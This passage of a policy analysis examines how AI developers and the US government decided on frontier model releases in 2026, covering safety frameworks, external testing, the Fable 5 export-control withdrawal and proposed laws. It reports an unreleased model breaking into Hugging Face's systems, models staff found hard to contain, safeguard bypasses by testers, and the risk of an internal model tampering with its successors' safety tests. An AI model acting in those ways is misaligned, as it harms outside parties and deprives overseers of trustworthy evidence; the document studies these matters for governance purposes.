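OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, announced that the company could not rule out Critical cyber capabilities in Astra, an upcoming model. Eleven days later, Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that OpenAI had paused two weeks of reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. The company was keeping its largest planned reinforcement learning run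 on hold. Much of its research on Astra and on cyber capabilities would also stay paused until it could meet a tougher security standard. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* concluded that the model had reached the Critical level. With the right tools and access, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

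A voluntary framework therefore did lead a company to give up something significant, two weeks of training in a race between a few developers. OpenAI stopped the work before it was sure that the model had crossed the framework's threshold. The framework probably wasn't the only reason for the pause. Another unreleased OpenAI model had recently broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* names both developments as signs of growing risk.

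But OpenAI made every judgement itself. It concluded that the threshold was close, and it decided how much work to pause and what would let the work resume. A reader might take the framework's phrase "halt further development" to mean stopping all work on Astra, but nobody outside the company had the authority to insist on that reading.

OpenAI was also rewriting the framework at the time, with good reason, since Axios describes most of the document as dating from 2023, well before anyone had seen a model like Astra. But under the framework's procedure, the advisory group only recommends changes, and the chief executive or a designee decides on them. The same person can therefore set the acceptance criteria and then judge whether a model meets them. Boeing, by contrast, can't relax the FAA's limit on catastrophic failures when a new aircraft comes close to exceeding it.

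### Anthropic weighs the risks against the benefits

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has changed more fundamentally. Version 3.4 took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* recounts that, in the original policy, Anthropic promised to pause development and deployment if its safeguards were not adequate for a model's next level of capability, regardless of what other companies did.

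Anthropic's current policy has two lists. The first contains the measures it plans to take regardless of what its competitors do. The second contains the measures the whole industry would have to take to keep catastrophic risks reliably low, and Anthropic states that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It promises to follow these only where it can be confident that the other relevant developers are doing the same. Anthropic also publishes periodic Risk Reports, in which it explains whether it thinks the risks of training or deploying its models are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world".

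Anthropic's reason is that the danger to society depends on all developers together. If one careful company paused while others continued, the companies with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose the chance to do safety research on the most advanced models. This argument is sound if the careful company is in fact more careful and its pausing would not slow the others. But every developer can believe that it meets these conditions, and a company weighing the benefits of its own product has an obvious reason to overestimate those benefits.

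OpenAI has a narrower version of the same exception. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first conclude that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it must announce the change and keep its safeguards "more protective" than the other developer's. Suppose, with invented figures, that OpenAI's filter lets through 5 per cent of attacks and a rival releases a similar model whose filter lets through 40 per cent. If OpenAI judged the extra harm to be small, it could let its own figure rise to 30 per cent, because its filter would still be more protective than the rival's.

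Anthropic's thresholds also leave a lot to its own judgment. A model reaches the threshold for automating AI research if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly have a lot to do with automation. In Anthropic's example, developers normally use three times as much computing power each year and make their methods three times as efficient, so progress amounts to a factor of 9 a year. Doubling the speed would fit two years' progress into one, a factor of 81 (9 × 9). But someone has to decide how much of a speed-up came from AI and how much from hiring more people or buying more chips. Anthropic has most of the data needed to decide this for its own research, while outsiders have very little.

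Anthropic does not think companies should keep this power forever. It acknowledges in its policy that developers may differ greatly on what makes a good risk assessment, and concludes that it would probably be best for third parties to govern all the relevant developers and "determine which such arguments are adequate". This goes further than the auditing schemes discussed earlier, in which outsiders check a company's claims but the company decides whether to accept the evaluation. Although Anthropic would gain from a rule that also bound its rivals, it is still striking that it supports giving someone else the final say over its own models.

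### The two procedures compared

| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who prepares the evidence | Staff, in a Capabilities Report and, if needed, a Safeguards Report | Subject-matter experts, with comments from colleagues |
| Who reviews it | The Safety Advisory Group, which the chief executive or a designee appoints | Staff; in some cases, outside reviewers of a Risk Report |
| Who accepts it | The chief executive or a designee, who makes "all final decisions" | The Responsible Scaling Officer, who makes the "ultimate determination" of how a model changes the risk analysis |
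| The test | Risks are "sufficiently minimized" | Risks are "justified by their corresponding benefits to the world" |
| Who can step in | The Board "may reverse a decision" | The Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review |
| What outside experts contribute | "One part of the holistic evidence" | Results that "contribute" to the launch decision |

The Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of trustees who help choose Anthropic's directors. Anthropic says that since April the trustees have had the right to request an outside review of a Risk Report, to approve the choice of reviewers, and to be briefed regularly by the company. None of these rights would stop a release by itself, but they address the main objection to developers hiring their own reviewers by making it harder for Anthropic to pick a friendly one.

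### How the written policies score

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the frameworks of twelve companies on each of 65 weighted criteria. The criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, fall into four groups: identifying risks, analysing them, treating them and governing the whole process. Each score came with a written reason and, where possible, a quotation from the company's document.

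Anthropic scored highest, at 34 per cent, and Cohere lowest, at 8 per cent. The median was 18 per cent. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54 per cent, three times the median, so impossible criteria don't fully explain the low scores.

The gap between best and typical practice was widest in governance, which covers who decides and who checks. The best practices combined would have scored 75 per cent in this area, while the median was 20 per cent. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from other industries, while some methods for analysing AI risks are still being developed. A company can name the person who can stop a launch without the new science it would need to estimate how often criminals will misuse a model.

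Most companies are vague about what they would do and who would decide. Many write that they "may consider" a serious step such as pausing development, and it is often unclear who has the final decision or a veto. OpenAI's framework is an exception on the second point because it names the chief executive. Only Anthropic described an executive risk officer in detail. Three others (G42, Cohere and Microsoft) mentioned something similar, but the rest, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, did not. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors, the employees who check whether a company follows its own rules.

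All twelve companies scored below 25 per cent for defining how much risk they would tolerate. They usually used words such as "severe" and "acceptable" without giving any measurable condition. Most also scored close to zero for looking for dangers they had not already thought of. Ziosi and colleagues found a similar weakness at an earlier stage, where most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems.

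The scores measure written commitments, so a company could behave well without writing much down, or publish an excellent framework and ignore it. The method cannot capture cases like Astra, where a reader of OpenAI's framework could not have told beforehand whether the company would really stop training. Stelling and colleagues also concede that they scored whether a commitment was present, not how good it was, and that the scoring involved subjective judgement. One of them, Siméon Campos, had led the work that supplied the benchmark, so the team was partly marking companies against its own idea of good practice.

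The results are also getting old. Anthropic earned its 34 per cent before it replaced its policy in February 2026, and a new score could be higher or lower. The new policy adds regular Risk Reports and gives the trust a role in outside reviews, but drops the unconditional promise to pause. Stelling and colleagues had already noticed that some companies weakened their commitments when they revised a framework, often without explaining why.

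### "Tested by" is not "accepted by"

Developers often list the outside organisations that tested a model. Readers can learn little from the list unless they know which version the testers had, how long they had it, and who controlled what the testers could publish.

Of the outsiders who took part in Anthropic's June tests, only the UK government's institute is known to have tested Fable 5's final safeguards. The institute got round them, and Anthropic published that result but did not delay the launch because of it.

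Outsiders can rarely tell how typical this is. Most outside assessments rely on public information and public products, according to Brundage and colleagues. When developers grant deeper access, they usually negotiate each contract individually, and few people see the terms. They can also strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of the results. Readers therefore don't know whether anyone softened or withheld a bad finding, and they may be unable to distinguish a tester who found nothing from one who was not allowed to publish.

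OpenAI decides case by case whether to involve outsiders. Under its Preparedness Framework, third parties evaluate a model's capabilities if OpenAI thinks the model warrants deeper testing and if such testing is "available and feasible". They also test its safeguards by attacking them, under similar conditions. The Safety Advisory Group "may opt" for an independent opinion on the evidence. Since the company's automated tests come first, a model that scores below the chosen thresholds may never reach an outside expert. This saves time on weak models, but if the automated tests miss a dangerous ability, independent experts may not get the chance to catch the mistake. Companies that have signed the EU's code have less freedom, because the code normally requires external evaluation.

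Outside reviewers of Anthropic's Risk Reports judge whether the evidence supports the reports' conclusions, whereas outside testers do things like attack a filter. Anthropic committed to these reviews cautiously. *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the company's promise in version 3.0 to "work towards a practice of" seeking public outside reviews, and the July version still describes such reviews as an aim. For AI that can automate research, Anthropic plans to have at least one disinterested outside expert review its reports.

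A reviewer can do more than a tester to expose a weak argument, because a Risk Report sets out the company's reasoning as well as its results. But even if the review is critical, Anthropic still decides whether to accept the evaluation. A modest improvement would be to ensure that directors see the criticism. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to give boards and executives the full, unredacted report even when the public gets a shorter one. They would let the company correct factual errors but not influence the conclusions. OpenAI's Board, which has the power to reverse a launch, could then decide whether to do so without relying on the chief executive's account of the auditors' findings.

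### Employees who disagree with the signature

On 24 November 2026, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many people at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their employer could safely release its strongest internal models. These models were far more powerful than anything on sale, and staff had found them difficult to contain or control in internal tests. Some of the employees expected to solve the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

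OpenAI replied that new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold models back. Neither company had released the models in question, so the report does not show that anyone approved a system the staff considered dangerous.

It is hard to know how much weight to give the report, because it says "many" without giving a number and because worried employees have more reason to talk to a journalist than their colleagues do. But these employees can see test results that no regulator or auditor has seen, and they have doubts even though a successful launch would probably make them richer. Their doubts deserve more weight than those of an outsider who has only read the system card.

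The report also exposes a weakness in having a single corporate signature. A launch document records that the company accepted the risk, but not whether nearly everyone who had studied the evidence agreed or whether most of them objected and an executive overruled them. That difference matters a great deal to anyone outside the company who has to rely on its acceptance.

OpenAI employees can ask for a summary of the test results and of the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation, subject to limits on very sensitive information. They can also raise concerns about violations of the framework or about how the company is applying it. But an engineer who thinks the company followed every step correctly and still accepted too much risk is disagreeing with the chief executive about what risk is tolerable, not reporting a violation. Under the framework, only the Board can overrule the chief executive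 on that question.

Letting the staff vote would be a poor solution. They are no more answerable to the public than the chief executive is, and if they all rely on the same flawed test, a large majority can be as wrong as one person. It would be more useful to report disagreements. When a British defence project rejects independent specialist advice, somebody must tell the official responsible for the whole programme. An AI company could likewise be required to tell its board, and perhaps the regulator, whenever an executive overrules the safety group, and to include the group's reasons. This would add almost no work when the two agree.

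### Use inside the company

According to Axios, staff were also debating whether to keep future frontier models for internal use only. Anthropic answered that keeping a model inside the company does not make it safe. The reason, according to its policy, is that it expects the danger from misaligned AI to arise first in systems that AI companies use heavily themselves. Such a system could interfere with the training of its successors, or with the evidence staff use to judge whether those successors are safe. In the worst case, the person who approves the next release would be relying on tests that the previous model had tampered with.

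OpenAI had a milder problem in July, when some staff using a model trained to work on long tasks saw failures that the company's pre-deployment tests had missed. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) explains that a persistent model has more opportunities to take unwanted actions. The company paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring the model's full sequence of actions, and then restored limited access.

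OpenAI reasonably sees this as a success for releasing models gradually, since a few hundred employees who know what to look for make better first users than millions of strangers. But the company had already accepted the evidence for internal use, and that evidence turned out to be incomplete. The consequences can also reach outside the company. An OpenAI model that was not on the market broke into Hugging Face's systems, and Hugging Face had no part in any decision about that model.

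OpenAI's Preparedness Framework applies to internal AI agents if they are a substantial advance on earlier systems. A model with High cyber capability needs safeguards against misalignment before large-scale internal use, and a Critical model needs safeguards during development. OpenAI's document for regulators is narrower, covering internal deployment only "in some cases" and only for the risk that a model evades human oversight.

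Since the summer, OpenAI has moved some of the scrutiny to earlier stages. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI would like these documents to become full safety cases, but admits it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November, separates three stages: research, when the company contains the model in a closed environment; internal deployment, when it tests and closely monitors the model's behaviour; and external deployment, when it also has to prevent large-scale misuse.

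Each of these stages needs its own acceptance because different people are at risk. During research, the danger falls mainly on the company and on anyone whose systems the model can reach if it escapes. After a public launch, it extends to anyone a criminal might target. A regulator that could approve only the launch would have had no say over the model that broke into Hugging Face. To prevent that kind of accident, an outsider would at least need to hear about a dangerous model before the company connects it to anything, which may be months before the release.

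## Government approval of AI models in the United States in 2026

Governments learned about new models early and tested them for two years before anyone in Washington tried to stop a release. From 2024, institutes in the United States and Britain did this testing under voluntary agreements with developers, which gave them access to the models but no say over the launch. The American institute is CAISI, part of NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency. NIST's first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, did not make the results public or cover every frontier developer, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026). On 5 May 2026, CAISI announced similar agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

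The White House was then arguing over an executive order on the same subject. A source told Axios' *AI+ Government* that CAISI had to take its announcement down soon after posting it.

### Executive Order 14409

President Trump signed the order on 2 June 2026. Anthropic's announcement in April that its Mythos model was unusually good at hacking had started the process, and officials spent weeks disagreeing about how compulsory the result should be. An earlier draft would have given the government 90 days with each model, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. The final text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), allows up to 30. It sets out this procedure:

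1. Within 60 days, the Treasury, the Defense Department and the Department of Homeland Security develop a classified benchmark that measures how good AI models are at cyber operations, and settle the threshold for a "covered frontier model".
2. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the US signals intelligence agency, decides which models are covered, after consulting other officials. A developer can ask about a model it is still building.
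3. The developer may give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The government and the developer together choose the trusted partners, who get the model early so that they can strengthen the defences of critical infrastructure.

The benchmark determines which models the government will examine. It is not an acceptance criterion, because the order does not specify what result would make a covered model safe enough, or what should happen if the examiners find something alarming. A developer that handed over a model on 1 March could give it to selected banks and hospitals from 31 March, but the order sets no date for public release. The benchmark also measures only cyber abilities, so the scheme would not cover a model that was poor at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon.

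Keeping such a benchmark secret could prevent its tasks from helping attackers or ending up in training data, but it also prevents a developer from checking for itself whether its model crosses the threshold. The developer depends on the agencies, which share their assessments "as appropriate".

Section 3(c) states that nothing in that part of the order authorises a compulsory licence or preclearance for new models. Section 5 denies anyone a right to enforce the order in court, so a developer could not sue under the order if the government kept its model for 40 days. Section 5 also leaves agencies' existing legal powers intact, including any power to restrict a model under another law. The Commerce Department used one such law ten days later.

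### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The evidence came from Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Amazon's researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software flaws and write code demonstrating how to exploit one of them. Their report reached the White House within days of the model's launch on 9 June.

On Friday 12 June, officials spent hours trying to persuade Anthropic to pull Fable. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) cites an Anthropic source who said the company received a call at 1 p.m. giving it 90 minutes to take down Fable and a second model because of a "national security threat". The Commerce Department's letter arrived at 5:21 p.m., and by about 10 p.m. users had lost access to Fable.

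In the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence before any foreign national, anywhere, could use either model. The requirement also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story carried by News Times, reports that Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

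The two sides disagreed about how serious Amazon's finding was. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said the bypass enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon" and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Senior officials called the export controls a last resort, according to Fortune's *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (2026). Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model the company tested, including its small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration.

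Anthropic has the better case on the narrow question of what Amazon's researchers obtained from Fable 5. Although it had a great deal of money at stake, it named the models it had compared, while the government published no evidence. But Anthropic's comparison does not show that the safeguards would have withstood a more ambitious attack. The UK AI Security Institute had already extended its own method to some multi-step attacks before the launch, so officials who worried about the filter had a better reason for concern than the report that prompted it.

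It is unclear who judged the evidence. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's export-control bureau (BIS), told a House committee in July that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". Asked whether BIS had done its own analysis, he said assessment was CAISI's job, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary export licence applications, but Kessler confirmed that they had not done so in this case and said the law did not require it. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers have since tested both the original and the improved safeguards and agree that they are "extraordinarily strong". If so, the Commerce Department's own experts thought highly of a filter that the department had treated as grounds for a worldwide ban. They may have reached that view only after 12 June, in which case the department imposed the ban before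 they had made that assessment.

Nobody published a criterion for how much resistance to bypasses is enough. Anthropic argued in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that if a narrow bypass were enough to recall a model, no frontier developer could release anything. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, agrees that perfect resistance is unattainable and that a rule requiring it may be incompatible with useful frontier models.

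### What it took to get the models back

Technical staff from Anthropic met Commerce officials on 15 June. On 26 June Lutnick wrote that "appropriate safeguards are in place" for certain trusted partners to use Mythos 5, and dropped the licence requirement for a list of organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Fable 5 remained unavailable. Mythos 5 came back first although it had fewer safeguards, which makes sense if officials were judging the users as well as the software, because a known company that defends a power grid is a smaller risk than an anonymous member of the public, even with a more dangerous tool.

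Four days later the department lifted the remaining controls, and Fable 5 returned on 1 July. Anthropic had by then trained a new filter that blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time. It also blocks harmless requests more often during ordinary programming.

Anthropic also made four commitments. It would give government partners early access to models that materially advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and to those models' safeguards, so that officials could test both before a broad release. It would tell the government quickly about significant bypasses, commit staff and computing power to joint research, and work towards a voluntary industry standard. Anthropic presents these partly as a continuation of existing work. Thomas, Freifeld and Seetharaman reported for Reuters that Lutnick, in his letter lifting the controls, reserved the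 right to reimpose the licence requirement if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed "to adhere to its commitments". Anthropic could therefore face the requirement again for withholding early access, which the executive order had described as voluntary ten days before the ban.

The original letter explained how to apply for a licence, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Part 756* sets out how to appeal against administrative actions under the export regulations. Anthropic got its models back by negotiating. Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) notes that Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June but dropped the case once access returned. The suit ended without a ruling on whether the order was lawful.

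### Is using a model an export?

Under the Commerce Department's interpretation, Anthropic exports something to France when a French engineer in Boston asks Fable 5 a question and reads the answer. Under the "deemed export" rule in US law, releasing controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States counts as exporting it to that person's country. Lawyers doubt that answering a question counts as releasing technology.

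Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the engineer never sees the model's weights, design or source code. In 2016 BIS explained that merely potential access to a technology does not count as releasing it. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), BIS also issued three advisory opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that treated remote use of cloud software as outside the export rules. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act to bring remote access under export control, which would have been unnecessary if the Commerce Department already had that power.

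A second difficulty is that one of the two grounds Lutnick cited is a rule about exports that might serve military intelligence in particular countries, such as China and Russia, yet the order also covered Canadians and Britons. The other allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The form of the order was less unusual, since BIS often sends companies private "is-informed" letters telling them that they now need a licence for a certain transaction. It has mostly used these letters for sales of chips and chip-making equipment to specific Chinese customers, and Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* calls the breadth of this one unprecedented.

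The government can argue that access to a model might amount to slowly handing over the technology, because a foreign company could put millions of questions to the model and train a copy on the answers, a process called distillation. The *Harvard Law Review* essay replies that the rules do not treat compiled software as a deemed export, even though an engineer can, with enough effort, work back from it to the source code. A narrower argument looks stronger. Rozenshtein (2026), a law professor, notes in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, which arguably includes some of a model's answers, such as working attack code. But to base an order on dangerous answers, the government would have to show that the filter lets them through, and the two sides disagreed about whether it did. Rozenshtein finds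 the legal authority plausible but the facts unclear.

Some commentators suspected that the June order was motivated by a grudge against Anthropic. The Pentagon had labelled the company a supply-chain risk earlier in the year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth publicly celebrated the order. The suspicion is reasonable but unproven, and the government's next action made it somewhat less convincing.

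### The GPT-5.6 preview

On 25 June, Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that the White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology had asked OpenAI to give its next model, GPT-5.6, only to a small group of partners at first. No one had reported a bypass this time. Axios' source said the offices made the request because the model had "Mythos-like" capability and officials wanted to be sure the safeguards were adequate. The source added that Lutnick wanted all relevant parts of the government to have "tested and approved" the model.

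OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) reports that the model's strongest version found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers, along with some of the building blocks of an attack, but did not produce a complete working exploit by itself. OpenAI judged the model to be below the Critical level in its Preparedness Framework. It conceded that such thresholds can't capture every way people might use a model, and gave that uncertainty as one reason for a phased release.

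OpenAI launched the preview on 26 June and said it did not want the arrangement to become "the long-term default". OpenAI wrote that it had shared the partners' participation with the government, which would be notification, but Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved the participation of around 20 companies.

CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI sent technical experts to Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had cleared the model for release, and OpenAI made it generally available two days later. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had made "many changes" during the talks but didn't describe any of them (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the two-week review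 removed a serious danger, fixed trivial faults or had no effect on safety.

A White House official denied that the government approves AI releases, telling Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that "no such permission is required or granted" and that the timing and scope of releases were entirely up to the companies.

| | Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | GPT-5.6 |
|---|---|---|
| What prompted action | Amazon's report of a way round the safeguards, after launch | The model's cyber abilities, before launch |
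| Who judged the evidence | The Commerce Secretary; CAISI's part in the first decision is unclear | White House offices and the Commerce Department, with tests by CAISI |
| Published criteria | None | None |
| Legal form | A binding order, with penalties | A request |
| Ways to object | Apply for a licence, negotiate or go to court | Refuse, and risk an order |
| Delay for the general public | 19 days without a model already on sale | 13 days between preview and release |

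OpenAI's case weakens the theory that the government was only pursuing Anthropic. It also fits Sacks's account, in which officials first asked Anthropic to act and issued the order only when it would not. OpenAI agreed and never received an order. Other developers could conclude that agreeing worked better than refusing.

### The framework nobody outside can read

In mid-July the administration started choosing which companies and agencies would get early access to future models, according to two people who spoke to CNBC for *The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models* (2026). Anthropic and OpenAI had previously chosen their own partners. Under the executive order, developers and the government were expected to make the selection together. A bank that gets a powerful model a month before its competitors can find and fix its own weaknesses first, so whoever chooses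 the recipients gives them a commercial advantage as well as a way to improve their security.

The order's 60 days ran out on 1 August. At the end of July, Hess (2026) reported in *White House reportedly approaches final framework for reviewing frontier models* that it was still uncertain how the review would work, which models it would cover and whether it was really voluntary. The administration reportedly finished the framework in early August and declined to publish it. In October, Conner (2026) was still asking in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* which models the framework covered and who had been allowed to see it. The Information reported in November that the administration was refusing to release information about the framework.

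Keeping test questions secret is easy to defend. There is much less reason to withhold how long a review lasts, which official makes the decision or whether a company can contest it, because publishing those details would not help an attacker.

Another of Conner's open questions was whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. This issue had already caused a dispute with Britain, when the administration asked developers to withhold models from the UK AI Security Institute, a request it reversed in October. Limiting how many bodies hold an unreleased model could improve security, since each one is another target for spies. But the British institute did some of the most thorough tests of Fable 5's safeguards, and if it had lost access, American officials would have lost an independent check on CAISI's results.

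### Is this licensing?

The administration maintains that developers decide. It says the order rules out any licence, all testing and meetings are voluntary, and OpenAI delayed its model voluntarily. The claim about licences is only partly right. Section 3(c) prevents anyone from using that part of the order as authority for a licensing scheme, but it does not stop the Commerce Department from requiring a licence under export law, as it did for foreign users of Fable 5.

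BIS chief Kessler connected the two in July. Asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, he said companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they don't follow the path in the executive order. This is the best evidence against the administration's description because it comes from the official who runs the export controls.

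The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the government's steps together amount to licensing, though no single one does, because the government now determines the standards, the early users and the release date. The centre is a liberal think tank that often opposes the president. Adam Conner wrote both this article and the October one in Lawfare, so they should count as one opinion. The article concedes that the June action may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. Its main concern is favouritism. It suggests that, under secret rules, one political party could become a trusted partner before an election while the other did not, or a president could hold back a company whose rival he had invested in. These cases are hypothetical, but nobody outside the government could detect a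 real one.

An agency that refuses a licence normally has to issue a decision that others can read and challenge. If no permission is "required or granted", as the White House official said, there is no refusal to appeal against, no record of reasons and no precedent for the next company. OpenAI had to wait for what it understood to be the government's consent, without the protections that usually accompany a licence.

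It is less certain that every developer would have to wait. The Congressional Research Service warned in July that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if major developers decline to take part, the definition of a covered model is too narrow, or the review is too short to find the danger. Kessler's threat helps only with the first gap, and it works mainly on companies that run their models on their own servers, where they can cut off access overnight. Kimi K2.7, from a Chinese developer, was one of the models that could find the same flaws as Fable 5 in Anthropic's tests. Isaac Harris of the Frontier Security Institute, a nonprofit, told Reuters it was unclear how the administration would treat equally dangerous Chinese models with weaker safeguards.

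### Proposals for a law

Many who objected to the June order want the government to have the power that the government used. On the night of the withdrawal, Anthropic said it supported a government power to block unsafe releases if the power came from a statute and the process was transparent, fair and "grounded in technical facts". Dario Amodei, its chief executive, had written days earlier that the power should depend on outside assessment and include protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions".

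The Center for American Progress proposes letting the executive branch restrict a model temporarily, under whatever legal authority it uses, as long as it discloses the restriction and courts can review it. Congress might also be able to override the restriction. These conditions would probably not have changed the first hours of the ban in June, since a court can't assess a software flaw in an afternoon. But Lutnick would have had to give reasons soon afterwards, and a judge could have asked why a bypass that reproduced the abilities of older models justified a worldwide ban. The proposal is less specific about what makes a model unsafe, so the judge would also have needed a criterion from another source.

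Third Way, a centre-left think tank, wants to make vetting mandatory, which would cover developers who decline to volunteer. Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, from November 2026, proposes extending oversight to the development of models. Frontier companies would have to assess their risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators inside their laboratories. The government could block risky training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause. The plan would have covered the unreleased OpenAI model that broke into Hugging Face. However, officials would have to judge a model from partial results, before anyone knew what it could do, which would require more expertise than deciding whether to approve a release.

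The bills in Congress share out the power differently:

- The FRONTIER Act would rely on licensed private verifiers and leave the Commerce Department to step in only when a catastrophe is imminent. The Center for American Progress regards it and a second bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, as early attempts at the problem.
- The Artificial Intelligence Civil Rights Act would require evaluations of certain AI models before deployment, according to the Congressional Research Service. The Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, a discussion draft, outlines rules on transparency, risk assessment and security testing for frontier models.
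- The Remote Access Security Act would let BIS control foreign access to restricted technology over the internet. It would repair much of the legal weakness in the June order, but it would not by itself tell a developer what makes a model safe enough.

The last bill could make matters worse if Congress passed it alone. Doubts about the department's authority are now one of the few limits on its discretion, and the bill would remove many of those doubts without adding criteria or a deadline. Mayer Brown, a law firm, suggests a more modest improvement that needs no new statute. Once BIS knows which technical features worry it, it could publish a control that applies to every developer, so that companies would know in advance when a model might raise concerns.

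Anthropic is working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a scale for scoring methods of bypassing a model's safeguards. It would measure how much ability an attacker gains beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the method works for, how little effort it takes and how easily others could find it. The method in Amazon's report would score low on the first measure if Anthropic's comparison is right. The scale would give officials and companies a common vocabulary, but someone would still have to choose the score at which a model must come off the market. The companies drafting it also sell the models or the computing power to run them.

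### Sacks's objection

Sacks sees proposals like Amodei's as an attempt to rig the market. He has long accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to get regulation that suits it, and he called the November plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios' *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). He is also skeptical of restrictions in general. In late June, after the administration had limited both companies' models, he wrote that the United States would abandon its pro-innovation strategy "at our peril", according to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026). Two weeks earlier, however, he had defended the order against Anthropic.

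Large AI companies might welcome a compulsory assessment because it would burden their smaller competitors more. If the assessment cost $5 million, a hypothetical figure, it would take 0.1 per cent of the revenue of a company that earns $5 billion a year and 10 per cent of the revenue of one that earns $50 million. The larger company would also have the staff to sit on the committees that write the tests.

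One reply is that Amodei's rules would apply only to frontier companies. The FRONTIER Act similarly reserves its compulsory audits for very large developers. A start-up would not pay for an assessment until it had grown into a serious competitor, so the burden would fall mostly on the companies asking for the rules. This answers the objection about start-ups reasonably well, as long as the threshold stays where it is. It is a weaker answer for a medium-sized company just below the threshold, which might decide not to grow past it.

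OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed Amodei's call for a slowdown in September. Supporters can also cite this as evidence that the idea is not one company's scheme against its rivals, but the reply is weak because these are the established companies, and someone who feared a cartel would expect them to agree.

The existing process is secret and case by case, so companies can capture it more easily than a public one, because a favour done in a private meeting leaves no record. Between June and July, what happened to two products depended on calls between chief executives and cabinet secretaries, and the first complaint came from a company that was investing in the developer while also working with the government. A small developer has no such access. Published criteria would at least let it see what it had to do, and a right of appeal would let it object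 if a larger rival got easier treatment.

Sacks's suspicion is still a reason to draft the law so that companies don't choose the tests or the people who grade them, and so that it states who pays. Amodei's plan would need those safeguards as much as any other, since evaluators who work inside a laboratory every day may come to see its problems the way its staff do. The FAA's experience with Boeing suggests that this can happen even when inspectors have legal authority.

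## What the public and affected groups say, and whether they have a vote

Companies, officials and their critics did most of the arguing in 2026 about who should control releases. Pollsters asked the public versions of the same question, mostly in the United States. More Americans want the government to make the final decision than want AI companies to make it, but many have no opinion, and the margin depends on the options a pollster offers.

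### Who people think should decide

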